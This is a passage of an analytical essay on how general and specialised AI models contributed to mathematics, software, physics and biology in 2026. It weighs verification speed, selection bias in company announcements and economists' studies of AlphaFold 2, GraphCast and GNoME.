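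### What coverage costs

The amount of training needed to cover many fields depends on how much practice in one field helps the others. Suppose a developer wants the same improvement in 20 fields, and one training package is enough for one field. Practice in any field also gives every other field a fraction *t* of the benefit. If practice in different fields teaches the same general skills, the benefits overlap. The developer then needs one full package for the first field and 1 − *t* of a package for each of the other 19, for a total of 1 + 19(1 − *t*) packages. If the benefits add up instead, the total is 20 / (1 + 19*t*) packages.

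| Value of *t* | Packages needed if benefits overlap | Packages needed if benefits add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.07 (like Xi and colleagues' smaller agents) | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.66 (like *Qwen-AgentWorld*) | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Even weak transfer would more than halve the total cost if the benefits from different domains added up, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they mostly overlap. A model trained on all 18,000 of their problems did about as well in each domain as a model trained on just that domain's 3,000, and only sometimes better, so the other 15,000 added little.

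For small models, computing is often the cheaper part of a package. Yin and colleagues trained each copy in 21 to 27 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Another group used about 1,500 GPU-hours and 46 times as many questions to train a model of the same size, which scored similarly in mathematics and code. Cheng and colleagues used about 11,500 GPU-hours for each of their final models. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, training one model would cost roughly $80 for Yin's group, $4,500 for the second group and $35,000 for Cheng's. Writing and checking 3,000 tasks would cost $450,000 if each task took an expert one hour at $150 an hour.

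A leading developer spends far more on computing, but it can afford to pay experts in many professions. Experts alone can't grade an answer that only an experiment can check. If each check used $100 of laboratory supplies, grading the 8,192 answers in one of Cheng and colleagues' training steps would cost $819,200, and the next step couldn't start until the cells in the experiments had grown.

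## Research results produced by general models, from mathematics to biology

The leading developers keep their training methods secret, but they publish some of the research their models produce. In 2026 that research covered mathematics, computer science, software, physics and biology. In every case people chose the problem, built the tools or checked the answer, so a result is evidence of a model's abilities only after someone separates the human work from the model's.

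### A counterexample in geometry

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the horizontal and vertical steps can be swapped or reversed. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances one unit and gives about 6*n* pairs.

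In a larger grid, points can have more neighbours at a single distance, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly. The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where *C* is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Any such δ disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

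The model's arrangements extend an idea already present in the grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into factors among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Multiplying two of these factors, with repeats allowed, gives 3 + 4*i*, 5 or 3 − 4*i*. Multiplying each of those by 1, −1, *i* or −*i* gives the 12 neighbours at distance 5.

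Erdős used more and more primes within this number system. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. More factors can be combined in more ways, which produces more pairs at the same distance.

The larger systems also contain more points, so the number of pairs has to grow faster than the number of points. If *f* measures the size of the system, there are at most B^f points and at least ½A^f pairs, where *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent is then about log A / log B, which stays the same as *f* grows and is above 1 when *A* is larger than *B*. Theory from the 1960s guarantees that suitable number systems exist.

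OpenAI tried a general-purpose reasoning model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding assistant to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians checked the proof by reading it, and simplified it after Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and kept the original output private, so outsiders can't follow every step the model took.

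People had missed the construction for understandable reasons. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains that someone would have needed to seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, explore other number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Sawin adds that the natural first step, replacing the Gaussian integers with one larger system, only reproduces Erdős's old bound. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample with a related method and made no progress.

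Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the same group would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if someone had gathered them to look for one. On that view, the model's advantage came less from depth than from drawing on many subfields and pursuing an unlikely idea. That is still a kind of generality, although only within mathematics.

Gowers, also one of the nine, at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon no longer be needed. Gowers was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because a machine might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For this result, the list might begin "look for a counterexample", then "generalise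 the best known construction", then "use larger and larger number systems with the same primes". Gowers guessed that AI had an advantage on problems with short lists, but also bet that its progress would continue.

### A proof, and a program to check it

Five months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a famous conjecture about waves that Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says that extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is far less concentrated at a typical moment than it can be at its most focused. For example, when a circular ripple runs inwards on a pond, the water rises sharply as the ripple reaches the centre, but a moment earlier or later the wave is spread around a ring and much lower.

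*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019, and that Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, and it follows from local smoothing. The model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settled Kakeya in every dimension. Its proof relies on a new auxiliary equation, which is probably the sort of idea that a list of generic hints would not supply. This makes the result harder to attribute to luck than a counterexample would be.

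The model produced the proof on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, was ready the next day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks every line of an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. OpenAI asked outside experts how to release the result and, on their advice, published both the ordinary proof and the Lean version.

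AI has made it easier to check mathematics as well as to produce it. Until recently, translating a proof into Lean, which can verify it, took experts so long that it was seldom done. In early September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

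Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). If a definition of "prime number" accidentally included 1, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A paper can also make claims that its formal version doesn't cover. In December, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is about shapes that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, which gives one counterexample, while the papers assert that there are infinitely many.

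### A faster algorithm that experts thought impossible

The third mathematical case overturned an assumption on which much of computer science had relied. In the problem called 3-SAT, a formula contains variables that can each be true or false, grouped in threes:

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)

The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every group true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible choices, about 10^30. Cleverer methods had reduced the work to roughly 1.3^n steps for *n* variables, which is still exponential. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, so better methods could lower the 1.3 but never reduce it to 1.

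OpenAI's models found an algorithm that beats every such bound. To illustrate the possible difference, suppose an algorithm took 2^√n steps for *n* variables (this is not the real formula). Going from 100 to 400 variables would multiply its work by about a thousand, but would multiply 1.3^n by about 10^34. Even an algorithm that fast would not settle whether P equals NP, because 2^√n still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The P versus NP question asks whether problems like 3-SAT have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than such a power.

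*OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the model found the refutation on 16 October and that OpenAI had a Lean version a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on the same date with no human input. The ability to find such refutations evidently doesn't depend on one company's methods.

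OpenAI invited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi to lead a team with Ryan Williams of MIT that would check and explain the result. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane. The three leaders wrote that their involvement was not a certification, because others needed to be able to reconstruct the argument and challenge it. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

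Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that problems in areas such as databases and computational biology have no fast algorithms. Those conclusions have now lost their main support. OpenAI acknowledges that practical algorithms based on the discovery will take much more research.

These three cases come from a much longer list. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results released in early October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems, and a way to multiply large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about n^2.25 steps. OpenAI's system had already proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. In November, Quanta Magazine reports, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a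 2009 conjecture about quantum computing.

### Software that came with its own tests

A program can come with a ready-made way to check that it works. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read. Bun's existing tests made this pace possible because they specified how the program should behave and could be rerun on every new version. Each failed test showed the model what to fix. People had built up those tests over years, and the old program already defined most of what the new one should do.

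The port is strong evidence that a model can work coherently on a very large job for days. It is weaker evidence that a model can design new software, because a team has to decide what users need before any test can check the result. Bun's tests also don't measure how easy the new code is to maintain.

### Physics without an experiment

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used such theories for decades and compared their predictions with data from particle accelerators. But nobody had proved that the four-dimensional theory is mathematically well defined, so that its equations describe a consistent object. Such a proof is half of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The other half, still open in late November 2026, is to prove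 that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI's model wrote an existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory on 9 September 2026. Nine days later it wrote one for quantum chromodynamics, which also includes quarks. OpenAI finished the formal check on 16 October. David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong force, led the outside experts. On their advice, OpenAI at first withheld the model's own text.

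In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but found that it lacked proper credit for the earlier human work it relies on. Wood had raised the same complaint about the unit distance proof. Poor attribution makes it harder to tell what a model contributed, because a step that seems original may come from a paper that few people remember.

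The result is mathematical, although its subject is physics. It required no new measurement and was checked in the same way as a theorem about prime numbers. It therefore adds a new subject to the earlier successes, but relies on the same kind of evidence. If a model proposed a new particle, physicists would still need an accelerator to look for it.

### An enzyme with no known function

The clearest biological counterpart comes from Anthropic, which set up its own laboratory in 2026. Its researchers studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that many common laboratory techniques rely on. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why new ones are easy to miss. Standard software searches a database for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features that researchers specify in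 advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody specified. A human expert can notice these but can't read billions of sequences.

About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours, according to Torres's *No. 027* (2026). If every copy ran the whole time, that is about 20,000 hours of work. The data covered 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

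One candidate belonged to a new family. In unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, Claude found a reverse transcriptase gene next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Claude had not been told to look for repeats, and Yoon and colleagues confirmed from the session transcripts that it found them by reading the DNA itself.

People did all the biochemistry. Experiments on infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria showed that the viruses copy the repeats into RNA, which appears as separate pieces. This suggests that the enzyme works with a set of different RNAs, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the enzyme's function is still unknown.

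The title's comparison with CRISPR shows how much work may remain. Scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Most of those 25 years went into finding out what the repeats do and how to control them. The new enzyme may also turn out to have no use.

In a collaboration between OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, thousands of AI agents analysed measurements from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that the agents connected the effects of disrupted genes with published research and proposed mechanisms for scientists to test. The 32 minutes exclude the time people had spent disrupting the genes and measuring the cells, and the time that testing the proposals will take.

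### Millennium Problems for biology

In September 2026, Samuel Rodriques, who works at the AI research organisations Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, published a list of twelve hard biology problems called the Millennium Problems, after the mathematical prizes. According to Torres, a standard laboratory must be able to check an answer to each problem against an objective, measurable result within days to weeks. Rodriques called the list "the last reasonable eval for AI in biology".

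The rule makes the list a fairer test of a model's ability, because a model can fail only by giving a wrong answer, not because the experiment would take ten years. But the rule also excludes much of what people want from biology. The list could include whether a protein binds its target, but not whether a drug prevents dementia, because researchers have to follow patients for years to find out.

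A model that solved all twelve problems would show that it can do original biology, but it would not speed up the slowest parts of the field. If each laboratory check took two weeks, a developer using the results as rewards could complete only 26 training steps a year, even with enough laboratories to test every answer at once.

### Why mathematics came first

The cases differ much more in how long it took to check an answer than in how long it took to find one.

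| Result | What the AI produced | Check | Time needed for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | A proof | Lean | One day |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | An algorithm and proof | Lean | One day |
| Yang–Mills theory | A proof | Formal verification, then experts | Five weeks, then further review |
| Bun | A program | Existing tests | Part of the 11-day project |
| Enzyme | A candidate, after a 21-hour search | Laboratory experiments | Function still unknown |

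Researchers discussed the contrast on 13 September 2026 at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai, where Kejun Ying compared cell data to letter counts. The explanations 季 reports cover all three reasons why a field may not speed up: the models lack the ability, results are hard to check, and physical processes are slow.

Two speakers attributed the success in mathematics to the fact that proofs can be checked. Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan said that once mathematicians have fully formalised a theorem, nobody needs to doubt its proof. Pinyan Lu of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics argued that formalisation turns proof into a search among moves with definite rules, which computers do far better than people. The astrophysicist Adam Frank similarly compares mathematics with chess. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), he argues that mathematics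 was always going to suit machines that apply formal rules, and that success there has limited implications for the rest of science.

Definite rules can't be the whole explanation, because computer scientists have had proof checkers since the late 1960s, and these only verify proofs and don't find them. A 50-step proof with 30 plausible moves at each step would leave about 10^74 sequences to search, so a model needs good judgement about which to try. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem, saw it run quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then work out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Easy checking probably helped developers train this judgement, but some of that judgement could be useful outside mathematics.

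Biologists at the forum described a shortage of measurements, which limits what any model can do. Yajie Zhao of Changping Laboratory noted that 98 percent of the human genome does not code for proteins. Large studies link genetic variants to diseases one at a time, but these associations can't explain how networks of genes cause illness. Zhao also complained that biologists already know many of the "discoveries" algorithms make. The enzyme is a counterexample, since no one had described its family before. However, the relevant evidence was already in the database as a complete sequence, while much of what biologists want to know about living cells is not in any database.

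Linfeng Zhang, founder of the Chinese company DP Technology, pointed out that a proof can be checked as either valid or invalid, but experimental evidence usually only makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If ten treated mice outlive ten untreated ones, the treatment may work or the difference may be chance. Zhang would like a formal language for scientific reasoning that does for science what Lean does for mathematics, but with probabilities instead of certainty. Such a language might catch faulty inferences, but it could not supply missing data.

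In materials science, physical work limits how much AI can speed up research. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, has been available for more than 20 years and still has few mature uses. Qian Cheng said the breakthrough for this field might be cutting the time from design to production from decades to three to five years. AI can already speed up the calculations, but they were never the slowest step. Zhang described the problem as slow feedback, since a computer can make billions of inferences in the time it takes to prepare one sample. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* likewise argues that many of biology's current bottlenecks are biophysical, not computational.

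These explanations lead to different predictions. If measurement is the main obstacle, better instruments could produce sudden progress, as decades of collected protein structures did for AlphaFold. If checking is the main obstacle, progress should come first in parts of biology with quick, decisive experiments, such as those on Rodriques's list. Slow physical processes would hold back even a field that had solved both problems. The enzyme case best fits the last two explanations, because the search took less than a day and the laboratory work is unfinished, but it is only one case.

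### What announcements leave out

Companies decide which problems to try and which successes to announce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published in August, presents "a selection of ten results". Torres reports that by late September the company had many more significant unreleased results. In early October it published hundreds. A monthly count of announcements would show a sudden leap, partly because of when OpenAI chose to publish.

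Failures are even harder to count. Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. About a third of the results released in early October came with formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems.

The number of successes in a field depends on three quantities:

announced successes = problems tried × success rate × share announced

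Suppose a company tries a model on 1,000 mathematics problems and 10 biology problems, and the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each one. The company should expect about 50 results in mathematics, but it has about a 60 percent chance of getting none in biology. The record would make the model look like a mathematical specialist even though it was equally likely to solve a problem in either field.

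The published successes are probably selected from a larger number of attempts. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A company can afford this when computers or a few readers can check the output, but running through a thousand laboratory problems would cost more. OpenAI studied how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, but it chose that problem because a model had already solved it. Success rates on lists of problems fixed in advance, in several fields, would be much better evidence of generality.

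The choice of problem can also depend on recent progress by human researchers. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. If a company did start from such a hint, its model would deserve credit for the proof but less for finding the approach.

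Mathematicians value a proof partly for the methods it gives them, so even a complete record of solved problems would not measure how fast a field is moving. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have required insights they could use elsewhere. Frank quotes an open letter from leading mathematicians warning that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. OpenAI partly accepts this distinction between answers and understanding. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the model's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

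The unit distance result led Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, using similar techniques. Bloom told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible. A result like this can speed up a field by making other researchers more productive, as well as by proving a theorem.

Paper submissions give a rough measure of output. Tammy Kolda and Daniel Appelo found that mathematicians submitted about 79 percent more papers to the preprint server arXiv in August 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest growth of any field. The number of expert referees had not changed, so if they could only just keep up in 2025, they could now read about 56 percent of the new papers. Formal proofs may make up some of the shortfall, but neither Kolda and Appelo's count nor the companies' announcements show how many of the additional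 papers anyone has checked.

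## Impact studies of systems built for one scientific task

The discoveries that general models made in 2026 are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on their fields. Researchers have had longer to study AlphaFold 2, the specialised model that predicts a protein's shape. Google DeepMind released it in July 2021 with about 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later expanded the free database to more than 200 million. Economists have since studied how biologists used these structures.

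### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids and returns the position of each one in space.

It starts from related sequences. Most proteins have relatives in other species, and databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences to compare. Suppose that in one protein the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch, and that opposite electric charges hold them together. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the protein may stop working unless position 85 changes too. The relatives that survived would look like this:

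| Species | Position 20 | Position 50 | Position 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − |
| B | − | + | + |
| C | + | − | − |
| D | − | − | + |

Positions 20 and 85 always have opposite charges, while position 50 varies independently of both. This suggests that 20 and 85 are neighbours in the folded protein, although they are far apart along the chain.

Next, the network builds a table with an entry for each pair of amino acids, which means 44,850 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. It revises these entries together because they constrain one another. If position 20 is close to 85, and 85 is close to 140, then 20 can't be far from 140. Finally, the network turns the table into coordinates, feeds the result back through the earlier steps to refine it, and gives each amino acid a confidence score. Proteins with few known relatives tend to get lower scores because the first step has little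 data to use.

The idea of using related sequences was not new. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a researcher's account of the field, traces the breakthrough to a decade of slow progress on that idea. According to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), biologists had access to all of AlphaFold 2's inputs before 2021, and AlphaFold 2 added the network that learned to extrapolate from them.

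### Fifty years of data and a blind test

The network learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined experimentally and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish a paper about it. Determining one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, reproducing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

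Developers also had a clear measure of success. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. The assessors treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Through 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

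None of this ability carries over to predicting whether a drug is toxic. AlphaFold 2 accepts only chains of amino acids, and most drugs are small molecules of other kinds. A new drug also has no relatives in other species whose mutations could provide clues. Toxicity depends on the dose and on what the body does with the drug. Paracetamol is safe at normal doses but toxic in an overdose, even though the proteins involved have the same structures at both doses. In an overdose, the liver turns some of the drug into a harmful by-product faster than it can neutralise it.

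Toxicity tests measure how a drug enters the blood, how the liver breaks it down, and whether it harms organs or DNA, often in animals. They produce different kinds of data with no common score. Knowing the shape of a liver enzyme might help a toxicologist, but only as one input among many.

AlphaFold 2's ability is narrow even within structural biology. *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (Scientific American, August 2026) reports that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules will bind to them. John Moult, a founder of CASP, called structure prediction "largely solved" in 2020, but that judgement applied to the benchmark.

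### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures from 2017 to early 2024 and found no sign that AlphaFold 2's predictions were replacing experiments. Laboratories kept depositing structures at about the same rate. They weren't just finishing old projects, since more than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold 2's release.

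Structural biologists did change how they worked after AlphaFold's release. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method for determining protein structures, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, which they usually supply by using the known structure of a similar protein as a starting model. They can also start from a predicted structure. Before the release, researchers used a starting model about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved structure than for those with one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, and more than half of the starting models reported for proteins without a similar solved structure came from AlphaFold.

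The shortcut helps only after someone has made the protein, purified it and grown a crystal, which may explain why total output didn't rise. One large American programme deposited structures for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it chose. Researchers may also have used the saved time to work on harder cases. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that structures linked to AlphaFold 2 were based on poorer X-ray data than others but were as good as could be expected from data of that quality.

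Biologists have reasons to keep checking AlphaFold 2's predictions by experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which the model meaningfully misplaced about 10 percent of the amino acids it had positioned with very high confidence. The model also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes with a drug attached. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a hostile account of the model, quotes a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6 percent of structural biologists usually or always trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation.

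Laboratories that competed with AlphaFold had to adapt sooner. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic groups that took part in CASP when AlphaFold's first version won in 2018. Groups led by specialists grew and hired more computer scientists, while those led by generalists shrank. The study covers the groups' staffing but not whether their research sped up.

### New territory or familiar ground?

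The release of AlphaFold 2 created something close to a natural experiment among biologists who use protein structures without solving them. In July 2021, 92 percent of the 546,646 proteins in Hill and Stein's data had no experimental structure. The rest already had one, so a prediction added little. Assuming that research on both groups would have changed at the same rate without AlphaFold 2, it raised the number of papers on the proteins without a structure by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40 percent.

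In a typical case, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-known protein, Tmem81, helped the team guess that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team tested the idea in further experiments and published the work in *Cell*.

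The 16 percent increase for unsolved proteins is relative to solved ones. On the same count, Hill and Stein's estimates imply that recorded papers per year fell after 2021 for both groups, by 39 percent for solved proteins and 29 percent for unsolved ones. Some of that fall probably reflects a delay in recording, since experts add papers to the database by hand. A delay that affects both groups equally wouldn't bias the comparison. The result is good evidence that researchers shifted their attention to unsolved proteins, but much weaker evidence that biology as a whole produced more.

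Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. They estimate that full high-confidence coverage raised the rate of experimental deposits by 41 percent. Hill and Stein found that total deposits stayed flat. Both results can be right if laboratories moved effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones.

Researchers disagree about whether experimenters moved into less familiar areas. In Mohnen and Gans's data, the increase came from proteins that already had a structure, for which further deposits rose by 64 percent. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those proteins were more often close relatives of ones already solved. Structures from new protein families and structures with novel folds became less common, while structures showing known proteins in new shapes or with other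 molecules attached became more common. Later models are trained on experimental structures, so they could have much richer data on familiar proteins and less on unfamiliar ones.

Sun and colleagues analyzed 245,396 structures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They called a structure novel if no earlier one came from the same group of similar sequences. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after the release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend, and the change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well.

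Their estimate depends on the old decline continuing in a straight line. This is a strong assumption because a falling share has to level off eventually. Mohnen and Gans instead compare proteins with one another in the same years and allow for how well studied each was, so a general levelling off is less likely to mislead them. But their method could miss a change that affected all proteins. Qian (2026), whose results Hill and Stein summarise, found that within narrow classes of protein, experimenters moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts best.

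### More structures, but more treatments?

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step in finding a drug is to test many small molecules against a target protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in a public database and found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a relative fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, so they could have missed a worthwhile increase. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private.

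Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a protein's structure isn't enough for a company to spend money on it as a target. Someone first has to show, in cells and animals, that the protein plays a part in a disease. Papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease have increased since about 2023, so drug research may follow. Hill and Stein doubt the other explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting, because approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of an estimated 4,500 suitable proteins.

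*Impacts of AI in Science*, a commissioned study of AlphaFold 2 by the Innovation Growth Lab, gives more favourable figures. It analysed 5 million publications, patents and structures. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the study found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more novel structures, and that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical structural biology. These are associations, which may arise because ambitious laboratories both adopt new tools early and do more important work. Many steps also remain between a citation in a clinical article and a treatment.

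The history of HIV drugs gives an idea of how far a protein structure is from an approved drug. Researchers published the structure of a key HIV enzyme in 1989 and used its shape to design molecules that block it. The first such drug, saquinavir, won approval in 1995, even though regulators hurried it through because of the AIDS epidemic. Drug development normally takes 10 to 15 years. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that no single task, even if fully automated, would meaningfully change the rate of drug discovery. That is probably too strong, since a reliable replacement for clinical trials would save years, but it is a fair description of structure prediction.

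### Weather and materials

AI weather forecasting reached its users faster. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a model trained on about 40 years of global weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats this step with its own output to forecast ten days. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In February 2025 the European centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one.

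Farmers and airlines can use a weather forecast directly, so no step comparable to a clinical trial follows it. The AI models still rely on older, physics-based software, which combines readings from satellites and weather stations into the estimate of the atmosphere that the models start from. The same software produced the records they were trained on.

Predicting new materials has been more contentious. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system trained on about 48,000 known stable crystals. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 would be stable, meaning roughly that they would not break down into other compounds. Kohli, who leads the company's science programme, equates this with 800 years of scientific progress, but acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the candidates.

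The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that are impractical for batteries. A related dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley whose researchers reported making about 40 new compounds in 17 days. A group including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed the data and concluded that none of them was new. They argued that in many cases the laboratory had made a known compound, in which atoms of different elements share the same sites at random, and misidentified it as a new, ordered one.

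GNoME may well have predicted stability accurately, but the 800-year figure rests on the assumption that materials science lacks stable compounds. Engineers need stable compounds that have a useful property and that someone can make at a reasonable price.

### When a specialised model is possible

Protein structure, weather and crystal stability each had plentiful data of one kind, a target that stayed the same while the model learned it, and an easy way to score predictions. Choosing medication for schizophrenia, which psychiatrists still do largely by trial and error, is a good test of whether these three conditions matter.

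| Problem | Data | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 170,000 solved structures in one format | A sequence's usual fold | Comparison with an unpublished structure |
| Weather | About 40 years of global records | The atmosphere, which obeys fixed laws | The weather that follows |
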